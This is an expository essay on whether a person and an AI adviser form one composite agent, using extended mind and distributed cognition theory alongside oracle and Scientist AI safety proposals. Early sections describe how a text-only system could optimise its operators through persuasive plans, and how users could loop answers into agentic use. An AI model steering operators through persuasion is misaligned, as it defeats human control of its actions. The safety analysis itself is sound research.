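# Extended mind and distributed cognition as accounts of human-AI composite agency

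## Why ask whether a person and an AI adviser are one agent?

Human-AI composite agency is the idea that a person and an AI system can together make up a single agent. It belongs to an older argument in philosophy and cognitive science about whether notebooks, instruments and other people can be parts of someone's thinking or only aids to it. The extended mind thesis and distributed cognition are the best-known versions of the view that they can be parts. The question also matters to AI safety researchers because one long-standing safety proposal relies on a clear division between a machine that thinks and people who act.

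In its simplest form, the proposal is that a powerful AI system is dangerous chiefly when it can act on the world in pursuit of goals. A system that only answers questions cannot act, so on this view it is not a dangerous agent, and people can use its intelligence while taking every action themselves.

An AI system may be restricted to answering questions, but people ask questions in order to act on the answers. Suppose a freight dispatcher asks such a system which truck should take a delayed load, and then sends that truck. The system alone may not be an agent, but the system and the dispatcher together take in the situation, plan and act. If that makes them one agent, then there is still an agent despite the restriction, and the dispatcher is part of it.

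An agent, here, is something that has goals and chooses actions to reach them. An advisory system is an AI system that gives a person answers, predictions or recommendations to act on or ignore. An oracle is an advisory system that its designers have restricted to answering questions. A general assistant that could book the truck itself is not an oracle, but it serves as an advisory system whenever the dispatcher only wants advice.

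Agency also comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system can have more or less of: representing its surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. They note that people do not usually count systems that recognise digits or predict protein structures as agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. They also allow that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. These points give some support to both halves of the reply, that a pure predictor may fall short of agency and that a whole can have agency of its own. The dispatcher's case is odder than a group, though, because only one of its two parts is clearly an agent on its own.

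### The step that the person supplies

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, divides what a standard agent does into five steps. The agent observes reality, builds a model from its observations, forecasts the effects of possible actions, chooses an action by how much it values those effects, and carries it out. It then observes the results and starts again. A "Planning Oracle" stops before the fifth step and hands its plan to human operators.

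Stopping there is harder than it sounds. Let U be a score for how good an outcome is, and let do(π) mean that the system outputs plan π. An ordinary agent picks the plan with the highest expected score, E[U | do(π)]. This score depends partly on whether the operators will obey, so a plan can score well by being persuasive. The Planning Oracle instead picks the plan with the highest E[U | do(π), the humans obey the plan]. This takes obedience as given, so being persuasive doesn't raise a plan's score. On Arbital's analysis, a system that is confined to text but lacks this condition is still a full agent, which acts through its text and treats the operators as part of the environment it optimises.

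That worry concerns an agent hidden inside the machine. The composite reply raises a different one, which would remain even if the hidden-agent problem were completely solved. Even if the Planning Oracle works exactly as its designers intended, a dispatcher who carries out the plan and reports the result completes the loop of planning, action and feedback. Some people want this division of labour. *Cyborgism*, an essay on using language models for alignment research, proposes that human intelligence should supply the "missing pieces" of agency.

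### From oracles to Scientist AI

Proposals for oracle AI predate today's language models. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow design poses considerable control problems. A later essay, *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, argues for stopping at oracles anyway, because a rogue employee could easily strip the restraints from a finished agent. It recommends keeping a high technological barrier between the systems people use and the free-roaming ones they want to forbid.

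The most developed current proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). It combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The safety argument rests on three "pillars" of agency: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (its preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (its ability to acquire and use knowledge). A person with locked-in syndrome, in the paper's example, may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most kinds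 of loss-of-control risk. Their design aims to eliminate goal-directedness and sharply limits affordances.

This argument has a gap, because the dispatcher has goals and can act, and so brings to the pair the two pillars that the designers removed from the machine. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or inadvertently, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, executing the answers through external software, and feeding the new observations back in. They propose a guardrail in which a further instance of Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm from a question or answer, and the system withholds the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. They add that technical measures will not be enough without law and regulation. However, a dispatcher with a keyboard and a telephone can follow the same steps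 by hand, without the external software and with no bad intent.

The 2026 version of the proposal defines its scope more precisely. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue for the safety of one component, the Predictor, whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions on the world. They prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the data about equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training could accidentally raise that share. They argue that both quantities are small. They exclude deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor and the safety of agentic systems that people build on top of one, and they state that the guarantees do not preclude using it as part of an agentic system. The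 theorem could therefore be correct and still leave open what kind of agent, if any, the Predictor and its user form together.

### Answer-only operation is a choice

In 2012 an oracle was a proposed machine that nobody could yet build. By late 2026 the leading models routinely act as agents, using software that developers call "tools". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the examples of fetching information from websites and clicking buttons on a user's behalf. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes two features, either of which makes an oracle agentic. One is autonomous control, where the system breaks a goal into smaller queries, evaluates partial results and decides when to stop. The other is access to an environment, such as files, databases and the web. Many deployed systems have both.

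Answer-only operation is therefore a design choice, not a limit of ability. The dispatcher's employer could let a model assign the trucks directly. If the employer keeps a person in between for safety, it matters how much safety the person adds. The same distinction also counts against the simple form of the answer-only argument, because a system can pursue a goal through many internal steps and still output only text.

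Many people will find the composite reply strained. On the ordinary view, the person is the agent and uses the AI system for their own purposes. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* defends this view as the "human-at-the-helm" thesis. A dispatcher who consults a road map does not merge with the map, and it is unclear why a better map, such as an AI adviser, should be different.

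### Which unit?

Whether a person and an AI adviser are one agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the thing under study. This problem already arises in AI research. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a capacity missing from a bare language model may appear in the larger system around it. Its example is the cooperative card game Hanabi, where adding explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. If extra software can give the whole system a capacity that the model lacks, perhaps a person can too. Three positions on human thinking differ on the right unit to study.

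According to the extended mind thesis, things outside the body can literally be part of a person's mind when they play the right role. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that a person and an outside resource, joined in a two-way interaction, form a cognitive system in its own right. Their best-known example is a man with Alzheimer's disease whose notebook serves as his memory. They argue that a process outside the head is cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head. In the dispatcher's case, the system would be the dispatcher and the model together, provided they are connected in the right way.

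Distributed cognition starts from the task. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, draw the boundary of a cognitive system around whatever elements work together in a cognitive process, wherever those elements are. Their examples include a ship's bridge and an airliner's cockpit. In the freight company, the system might be the whole dispatch office, including the load board, the drivers on the radio, the rules about working hours and the language model. No single person has to be at the centre of such a system, whereas the extended mind thesis always starts with a person whose mind is supposed to extend.

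The embedded view holds that thinking takes place inside the person, even when it depends heavily on outside tools. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, gives the example of someone who wants to speak to a friend, the only other person in the room. A quick look for anything that moves is enough to find the friend, without comparing everything in sight to a detailed memory of the friend's face. The surroundings make the mental work easier without becoming part of the mind. Rupert treats the embedded and extended views as competing explanations and prefers the embedded view unless the extended view explains more, because the embedded view requires less revision of existing theory. On the embedded view, the dispatcher is the thinker, and the model is a very useful feature of the dispatcher's surroundings.

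Recent writers on language models divide along the same line. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a professional and a model form one cognitive unit when, among other conditions, the model is reliably available and each side adapts to the other. Asking which of them had a thought is then as arbitrary as asking which brain region had it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues instead that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended", because the original conditions for an extended mind include automatic endorsement of what the resource delivers, which is also the main way teams of people and AI systems fail. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, since people use the same model in very different ways.

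### The dispatcher

One example can illustrate those differences. A dispatcher at a freight company assigns loads to drivers. The company has a language model that can only answer questions in text and cannot send orders or access the company's systems. An accident closes a motorway, and a refrigerated trailer is stuck behind it. The dispatcher describes the situation to the model and asks what to do. The model recommends sending a second driver to meet the trailer at a depot off the next exit, and the dispatcher arranges this by telephone. The example has three versions.

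1. A single consultation. The dispatcher asks the model on this one unusual afternoon and otherwise works from experience.
2. Daily use with checking. The dispatcher asks about most assignments, compares each answer with the traffic map and the drivers' remaining legal hours, and overrules some of them.
3. Constant use without checking. The dispatcher asks about every assignment, carries out each answer as it arrives, types in what happened and asks for the next step.

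The model and the restriction on it are the same in all three versions, so anyone who considers only the model must judge them alike. But constant use without checking is almost exactly how Bengio and colleagues say their system could be turned into an agent, and a single consultation is nothing like it. Clark and Chalmers would also distinguish the cases, since they are much less willing to credit someone with a standing belief because of a book consulted only once.

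### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that the dispatcher and the model are "one" may mean any of three things. They may mean that the pair thought together, so that working out the trailer swap was a single process that took place partly in each. Such a process could last ten minutes and never happen again. They may mean that the pair is one cognitive system, a lasting unit whose memory and beliefs are partly in the model. Or they may mean that the pair is one agent, which has its own goals and selects actions to reach them.

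None of these claims follows from another. People who brainstorm may think together for an hour and then go home with separate memories and plans. A system can also represent the world and make predictions without choosing any action, as a protein-structure predictor does. The composite reply to the answer-only argument depends on the claim about agency, but most of the evidence from the extended mind and distributed cognition literature concerns shared thinking and cognitive systems.

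## What did Clark and Chalmers argue, and does it cover advice?

Clark and Chalmers argue that some thinking takes place outside the head and, more boldly, that some of a person's beliefs are located there too. (A footnote lists the authors "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", so Chalmers was the less convinced of the two.) Their main examples are a button and a notebook. Neither gives advice, so it is not obvious that the argument also applies to an AI adviser.

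The argument has seven steps. The first four concern thinking and the other three concern belief.

1. Three people look at shapes on a screen and judge whether each shape would fit into a socket. One has to turn the shape in the imagination. Another can do that or press a button that turns the image. The third, in a science-fiction future, has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Using the implant seems to be thinking, just as using the imagination is. The button does the same computation as the implant, but outside the skull, and whether the skull matters is the very point in dispute.
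2. People really face this choice. Players of the video game Tetris steer falling shapes into gaps and can turn them with a button. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to choose the button. Doing it in the head takes about 1,000. Players also press the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to move it into place.
3. The parity principle, the test of whether an outside process would count as cognitive inside the head, generalises from these cases. It applies where "we would have no hesitation in recognizing" the inner version as part of the thinking.
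4. A person and a resource in two-way interaction make up a "coupled system", which counts as cognitive because the two together control what the person does. Without the resource the person becomes less capable, much as if part of the brain were missing.
5. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook that he always carries and walks there too. Since the notebook serves as his memory, he also had the belief before he looked.
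6. Someone might reply that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. But Otto relies on the notebook all the time, so it would then have to appear in the explanation of almost everything he does. That is "one step too many", because nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.
7. Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but his notebook wrongly gives the address as 51st Street, and he walks to 51st Street. The two men have different beliefs and identical brains, so the difference in belief must lie outside their heads.

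### What the Tetris players were doing

The timings come from Kirsh and Maglio (1994), *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, and they are rough. A player can turn a shape on the screen in about 100 milliseconds at the fastest. Turning it mentally takes an estimated 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, based on a pilot test in which three players judged whether pairs of shapes matched. The gap is large enough that turning the shape on the screen would still be faster even if these figures were considerably off.

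Their evidence suggests that players turn shapes for reasons besides placing them. Placing a shape with four orientations should take one and a half turns on average, but players turned such shapes more often than that. Occasionally they turned a shape within 100 milliseconds of its appearance, before it had fully entered the screen. An early turn exposes the hidden part of a shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does. Players were more likely to turn a shape early when neither the visible part nor its column on the screen was enough to identify it.

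Kirsh and Maglio call such a move an epistemic action, a physical action whose main function is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable. A pragmatic action brings someone closer to a physical goal. The freight dispatcher's question to the model about what to do with the stranded trailer is an epistemic action, and the phone call that sends a second driver is a pragmatic one.

These measurements don't show that the button is part of the player's mind, because a supporter of the embedded view can accept them all and say that players use the screen to help them think. Concluding that the button is part of the mind also requires the parity principle. Critics accuse the principle's defenders of a coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a thing is part of a mind from the fact that it interacts with one.

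Clark and Chalmers give more space to a different worry, that people always have their mental abilities with them but can be separated from their tools. They grant that there is "something to this objection", and answer that the coupling must be reliable. A pocket calculator can be as reliable as a brain, they argue, if it is always there when its owner needs it. Occasional interruptions don't matter, because sleep and drink interrupt the brain too.

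The parity principle does not clearly cover advice. It applies where people would not hesitate to count a process as part of someone's thinking if it happened in the head. If an unconscious part of the dispatcher's brain worked out the trailer swap and delivered it as a hunch, most people would call that thinking, so by parity the model's work on the same problem should count too. But the model supplies the judgement itself, whereas the Tetris button only turns the shape and leaves the player to judge whether it fits. If something in the head reasoned through whole problems and reported its conclusions in sentences, many people would hesitate to count its work as the person's own thinking, because it might seem like a second thinker.

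### The four features of Otto's case

The argument about belief is harder to transfer. Clark and Chalmers do not hold that every handy record is a belief. They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life. When its information would be relevant, he rarely acts without looking.
2. The information is directly available without difficulty.
3. Otto automatically endorses whatever he retrieves.
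4. Otto consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are confident that the first three matter. They call the status of the fourth "arguable", since a person could perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without consciously endorsing them. In a footnote, they suggest that one might drop the requirement of past endorsement, or give history some weight as long as present features matter most.

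This doubtful fourth feature separates advice from memory. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself. The dispatcher had never thought of meeting the trailer at the depot until the model proposed it, so there was no earlier endorsement and no record resulting from one. That is true whether the dispatcher consults the model once, checks its answers daily or obeys it all day. The dispatcher who obeys all day has the other three features. The one who checks lacks automatic endorsement, and the one who asks once lacks constant use.

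The "one step too many" argument is also weaker for advice. Otto already knew the address in whatever sense Inga did, so mentioning the notebook adds little to an explanation of his walk. Mentioning the model adds much more to an explanation of the trailer swap, because the model produced the plan. Twin dispatchers illustrate the same difference. Suppose they are physically identical, but one has a model that would recommend the depot and the other has a model that would recommend waiting for the road to clear. It would be strange to say that they already disagree about the trailer before either has asked. Otto and Twin Otto do disagree in advance, because each has an address on paper that he once accepted.

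A defender could point out that human memory does not store ready-made answers either. Clark's *Memento's Revenge* (2010), a reply to critics, accepts that people largely reconstruct what they recall, and that the line between remembering and reasoning may be blurred. If so, a model is not disqualified merely because it composes its answers on demand, but the dispatcher still has not accepted those answers beforehand.

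Terry Dartnall put a similar case to Clark, in which someone has a chip in the head that gives access to a treatise on nuclear physics. Dartnall denies that this person thereby knows nuclear physics. Clark replies by comparing the chip to memorising a Latin text without understanding it, which he thinks still counts as acquiring some kind of knowledge. But this is knowledge of the words. A person who recites a Latin sentence without understanding it does not believe what it says, and the argument about Otto was supposed to show that he has a belief. The reciter has also studied the text, which the owner of the chip may never have done.

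So if the fourth feature is necessary, new advice is not among the user's beliefs until the user accepts it. If the feature is not necessary, a sufficiently trusting dispatcher already believes every answer the model would give about freight, including thousands that nobody will ever ask for. Philosophers call this result cognitive bloat. Clark and Chalmers raise a small version of it when they ask whether a reader believes the contents of a page before reading it, but they decline to give a categorical answer.

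Clark drops past endorsement when he restates the conditions. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, its information must be easy to access, and the person must endorse that information more or less automatically. The endorsement condition excludes most advice. Clark gives other people's opinions as an example of information that people normally scrutinise, and he says that mobile access to Google fails for the same reason.

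Clark and Chalmers also wrote in 1998 that the Internet would probably fail their criteria for being part of a person's mind, unless the person was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Few people may have fit that description at the time, but it now fits the dispatcher who carries out every answer unchecked, and probably many real people.

Old advice fits Clark and Chalmers's account more easily than new advice. Suppose the dispatcher accepts the model's suggestion, adds it to a list of standing procedures, and from then on routinely consults the list and trusts it. All four features are then present, and the list closely resembles Otto's notebook. An automatic log of every conversation resembles it less, because the log also keeps the answers the dispatcher rejected.

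### Partners, accountants and doctors

The 1998 paper's discussion of other people gives more support for counting advisers as part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's mental states could not consist partly of another's. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. A waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a regular customer's beliefs about favourite meals. Clark and Chalmers also mention secretaries, accountants and collaborators. The central requirement is a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, which a relationship may meet in one area of life but not in others.

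These examples differ in where the information comes from. The waiter remembers what the customer has ordered before, so the information comes from the customer's own choices. An accountant works out figures that the client has never seen, and a collaborator has ideas of their own. If the client's beliefs about their finances can be partly in the accountant, the theory already allows for content that originates with someone else. But the paper mentions accountants and collaborators in only half a sentence, and does not explain how they would satisfy the fourth feature.

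An earlier draft has two footnotes on this subject that the published text lacks. One quotes a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name and whose wife served as his "memory bank" at crowded tournaments. The other takes up the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh, although arthritis is a disease of the joints. Clark and Chalmers ask whether their reasoning might give such a patient extended beliefs if he always defers to a doctor when acting on the disease. They answer "Perhaps so", provided that he has an active relationship with the doctor, and suggest that he would then have something like a true belief in some other disease of the thigh.

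That is a surprising belief to attribute to someone who would tell you that it was arthritis. By the same reasoning, a deferential dispatcher could believe in the model's plan before hearing it, even while privately expecting a different one. The missing footnote proves little about what Clark and Chalmers came to think, but it does show that they had considered expert advice and were prepared to extend the theory to it, at least in part. Clark was later more cautious, holding that other people typically do not count as parts of one's mind but could in rare cases.

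### When the outside part does something different

The notebook suits the parity principle because Otto uses it to replace an ability he has lost, but people mostly ask for advice because the adviser can do something they never could. In *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, Sutton separates two "waves" of argument for the extended mind. The first relies on parity and the second on complementarity, the idea that an outside resource can belong to a cognitive system even if it works quite differently from a brain, because the different parts make different contributions to the same activity.

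Sutton argues from complementarity that people write things down because entries in a notebook stay as written, while memories in a brain blend, interfere with one another and change. Critics of the extended mind cite such differences as evidence that the notebook is not a kind of memory. Sutton notes that Clark took the complementarity line as early as 1998, when he replied to a critic that sameness of function was not necessary for extended cognition and was at most part of a sufficient condition. On this view, Otto is a special case in which the outside resource happens to do just what a brain could have done.

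Sutton illustrates the idea with Evelyn Tribble's research on Shakespeare's theatre. Between 1594 and 1597 a leading actor, Edward Alleyn, had to master about seventy-one roles, more than fifty of them new. Actors worked from scripts with only the barest cues, not the full text of a play, and from a large sheet, probably on a wall, that showed the entrances and the division into scenes. Tribble argues that these papers, which modern scholars had found maddeningly incomplete, were useful because they were so sparse, since an actor could quickly see where to be and when, and the stage, the verse and the other players prompted the rest. The whole performance therefore didn't have to be contained in the papers or in any one person's memory.

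Advice fits the complementarity view much better than it fits parity. Once the dispatcher has typed in the details, the model can compare dozens of combinations of drivers and routes in seconds. No dispatcher's brain works that way, which on this view is a good reason to pair them. The fourth feature also matters less, because the outside part no longer has to store the person's own past conclusions. Sutton, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The psychology of memory, extended cognition, and socially distributed remembering*, take the same approach to people who remember things together, and count decision-making as well as memory among the activities that such hybrid systems can transform.

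But every useful tool complements its user, as a crane complements a builder's arms, so complementarity alone is not enough to distinguish a single cognitive system from a person with good equipment. Sutton treats conditions such as access, use and endorsement as matters of degree. He expects many uncertain cases and accepts them because he wants a framework for comparing different kinds of coupling. That is reasonable for a research programme, but less helpful to someone who needs to know whether the dispatcher and the model form a single cognitive system.

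In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose a new category, "midtended" cognition, for hybrid processes in which a person creates something with generative AI. They place it between intended creation, which the person steers from within, and extended cognition. The trailer plan would be a natural candidate, since the dispatcher asked for it and approved it but did not think of it.

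### Content and control

Clark also answers two objections that would exclude a language model along with the notebook. One comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argue that ink marks have only "derived" content, meaning that they represent things only because people have agreed on what they mean. Brain states have meaning without such agreement, they argue, and thinking requires that kind of meaning. Clark doubts the distinction, and argues that the objection would fail even if the distinction held. Someone who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles is thinking, even though convention determines what the overlap means. He also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later, and expects everyone to agree that the pictures would be part of Martian memory. He concludes that, at most, symbols with derived content must be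 linked to states with content of their own. Otto's understanding of what he reads provides that link.

The dispatcher's understanding could do the same for a model's answers, whether or not the model understands anything. Yet the objection would be odd if the model did understand. A system with meaningful states of its own would pass Adams and Aizawa's test more easily than a notebook does, but would also look more like another mind and less like part of the dispatcher's.

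The second objection concerns control. Keith Butler argues that the brain always has the final say, so outside resources are not part of the real cognitive system. Clark replies by applying the same test inside the head. If only the frontal lobes had the final say, the mind would shrink to the frontal lobes. Long-term memory doesn't make final decisions either, and a theory that excluded it would leave out most of what makes a person who they are.

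Clark's reply is a good answer to Butler. It means that the dispatcher's power to reject the model's advice does not by itself keep the model out of the dispatcher's mind. But the answer-only safety proposal depends on who decides, which Clark's reply does not settle. A resource can be part of someone's thinking without controlling what they do, as with Otto's notebook.

Clark and Chalmers come closest to the idea of a composite agent at the end of their paper, where they conclude that Otto "himself is best regarded as an extended system" made up of an organism and its outside resources. They recommend seeing agents as "spread into the world". (Brie Gertler later objected that agents who spread this far would end up performing too many actions.) Their conclusion can be read in two ways, using a distinction that Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues draw in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (2018).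 In the narrow version of the extended mind, pieces of the surroundings become parts of the agent, so a dispatcher who absorbs the model is still the dispatcher, with better means of getting loads delivered. In the broader version, the person and the surroundings form a hybrid system. That system does have two parts, but Otto's example provides no reason to credit it with aims of its own, since Otto wanted to see the exhibition and used the notebook only to find out where it was.

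## What did Hutchins find on a ship's bridge and in a cockpit?

Otto's case involves one person and a notebook. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, studied work in which several people and many instruments produce an answer that nobody works out alone. His two best-known studies, of a navy ship entering harbour and an airliner preparing to land, are the classic evidence for distributed cognition.

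Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that he began his shipboard research in 1984 intending to study how individuals think, and realised only after his first period at sea how much it mattered that the crew shared the thinking. He therefore treated the whole navigation team as the system that computes.

Hutchins follows representations, meaning any physical patterns that stand for something, such as a spoken number, a pencil line or the position of a pointer. He notes where each one appears, who or what turns it into another, and what the next person has to do with it. He uses "computation" to mean the whole process of creating, transforming and passing on representations, whether it happens in a head, between two people or on paper. Anyone standing on the bridge can read the log and hear the telephone, whereas a psychologist has to infer what goes on inside a head. The observer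 still needs to know the job. Hutchins had navigated racing yachts, and for the cockpit study he drew on his training as a pilot and on more than 100 flights as an observer.

### Fixing the ship's position

Hutchins calls the ship the *Palau*, which is a pseudonym. It carried helicopters for amphibious landings, and he watched its crew bring it through San Diego harbour. On the open sea, one person can usually do the navigation. Close to land the ship needs a new position every few minutes, which can be too much work for one person. In *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of *Cognition in the Wild*, Charles Bazerman describes a team of up to ten people who usually repeat the "fix cycle" every three minutes:

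1. Two bearing takers stand on opposite sides of the ship. Each has an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale. At an announced moment they aim at landmarks that the team has already chosen, and read off each landmark's bearing, which is its direction from the ship in degrees. This turns a view of the harbour into three-digit numbers.
2. The bearing takers report the numbers by telephone to a recorder on the bridge.
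3. The recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The log preserves what the telephone call does not.
4. The plotter sets each number on a "hoey", a kind of protractor with a long arm, and lines the tool up with the landmark's symbol on the chart. The number is now a direction again.
5. The plotter draws a pencil line along the arm. The ship must be somewhere on this line. Lines from three landmarks form a small triangle where they cross, and the ship is there.

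Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, which the team can compare with the chart. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes a passage in which Hutchins writes that each step is "a trivial task for the person who performs it", but that the steps, done in the right order, compute the ship's position.

A bearing taker can do the job perfectly without knowing where the ship is, and the plotter, who does know, may not have looked at a single landmark. Even the navigator, who supervises and understands the whole procedure, works mainly from the chart and the log. Bazerman concludes that no one is aware of everything happening at any moment.

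A sailor may understand more than one job. Seifert and Hutchins point out in *Learning from Error* that novices start by taking bearings and move up to recording and plotting, the same path the data follows. The plotter has usually done all the earlier jobs, but nobody has a complete view of the current round.

The tools also change what people need to know. A navigator can find the ship's speed by measuring the distance in yards between two positions plotted three minutes apart and dropping the last two digits. If the distance is 1,500 yards, the speed is 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). The rule works because a nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so each knot of speed moves the ship about 100 yards in three minutes. Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, notes that virtually all ship navigators can use this rule but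 few know why it works. In *Cognition in the Wild*, he argues that such tools replace one problem with another that needs different abilities, rather than amplifying anyone's abilities. In this case, the navigator reads a scale instead of doing division.

Seifert and Hutchins studied teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. But the teams caught and corrected virtually all of these errors themselves, so the final positions did not show how many there had been. The triangle helps a great deal in catching errors, because two lines will cross somewhere even if one is badly wrong, but a third line that misses the crossing reveals a problem.

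They list four requirements for detecting an error: access to the mistake or some sign of it, enough knowledge to expect something different, spare attention, and a suitable perspective. The bearing takers often lacked a suitable perspective. They behaved like "meter readers", reporting strings of digits without thinking of them as directions, so they missed errors they could have recognised. The plotter had to turn the same digits into a line on a chart, which made errors much easier to notice.

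### When the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins was filming on the bridge when the ship lost its main gyrocompass while entering a narrow channel. Until then, the bearing takers could read a landmark's true bearing, its direction measured from true north, straight from the instrument. Now they could only measure its direction relative to the ship's bow, and the team had to calculate the rest:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

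The compass heading is the direction of the bow according to the magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetic influence and changes with its heading. Variation corrects for the local difference between magnetic north and true north. On a given heading, these three terms are the same for every landmark, and only the relative bearing differs. A team can therefore add the three terms once and use the sum for all three lines, if it finds a way to organise the work like that.

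At first the crew left out deviation. They tried different ways of combining the other three terms while they plotted 38 lines of position, and the triangles grew. The plotter complained about their size and tried to find out which line was wrong. In fact all three were wrong by the same amount. (An equal error in every bearing still opens up the triangle, unless the ship happens to lie on the circle that passes through all three landmarks.)

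In the video, Hutchins reports, the plotter then placed the hoey on the chart and swung its arm slightly clockwise from one of the lines, which would have made the triangle smaller. He did the same for a second landmark. As he began to set the hoey for the third, he drew a sharp breath and stopped. He went to look at the deviation table beside the magnetic compass and came back saying "add three to everything". He replotted the lines with three degrees added to each, and they formed a small triangle.

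Hutchins suggests that the plotter's physical memory of turning the arm clockwise combined with the sight of the degree scale, where the numbers increase clockwise. He calls this speculation, and says that his 1995 analysis, which left out the body, did not explain the discovery. Whatever the mechanism was, one man found the missing term while using a tool, so this part of the recovery fits the extended mind thesis at least as well as a theory about teams.

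The new division of labour is better evidence for team-level cognition. Hutchins (1991) argues in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that it arose without anyone reflecting on it, as individuals adapted to what looked like local demands. The participants may have understood the arrangement once it existed, but in his view the organisation discovered it before any of them did.

The case shows that a team can arrive at a workable method that nobody in it designed, but "discovered" is a strong word for this. People who take the same shortcut across a lawn can wear a good path without planning one, and few would say that the walkers as a group discovered the route. Because this is a detailed study of one crew in one emergency, it gives little evidence of how often teams manage this.

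### How the cockpit remembers

The fix cycle computes a new position every few minutes. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins studies how a crew keeps information until it needs it. An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight and cannot hold the aircraft up at landing speeds. As the aircraft slows down, the crew extends slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and rear edges that enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, and flying below it brings the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wing stops producing enough lift. Extending the surfaces at too high a speed puts a heavy load on them, so the crew must match settings to speeds fairly precisely. The speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew needs a new set for every landing.

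Hutchins describes the procedure for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. One pilot flies the aircraft while the other handles the radio, the checklists and other duties.

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is still time to spare, the non-flying pilot reads the aircraft's weight from an instrument, 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example. The pilot opens a booklet of printed speed cards to the one for 122,000 pounds and props it up where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128 knots.

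The non-flying pilot then reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot reads them back. Each pilot has a round airspeed dial with "speed bugs", small pointers that slide along its rim, and sets four of them to the speeds on the card.

Later, as the needle falls towards the bug at 227 knots, the flying pilot calls for the slats. The non-flying pilot checks that the speed is right and moves the handle to the matching label. On the final approach, both pilots compare the bugs on their own dial with those on the other dial and with the card, and confirm the check aloud. At 500 feet the non-flying pilot calls out the height, the difference from the target speed ("plus four" means four knots too fast) and the rate of descent. From then on, the non-flying pilot speaks up whenever the speed is more than five knots off.

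By this stage the cockpit holds the speeds in several forms, which last for very different lengths of time.

| Form | How long it lasts | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet of speed cards | The working life of the aircraft | Ties each weight to its speeds, so choosing the right weight gives the right speeds |
| Card on display | The rest of the flight | Lets either pilot recheck the speeds and the weight behind them |
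| Spoken numbers | A moment | Reach the flying pilot by ear when the eyes are busy |
| Speed bugs | One approach | Replace recall and comparison of numbers with a glance |
| Pilots' own memories | Unknown | Help them notice a speed that looks wrong for the weight |

Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call speed bugs memory aids, as people usually do, because they do nothing to improve a pilot's memory. They let the pilot see whether the needle is near a pointer instead of remembering a speed, reading the dial and comparing the two numbers. The right speed is still available at the right moment, but the pilot no longer has to recall it. Hutchins therefore calls the bugs "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds". By memory he means that the system creates a representation, keeps it and later uses it to organise what happens.

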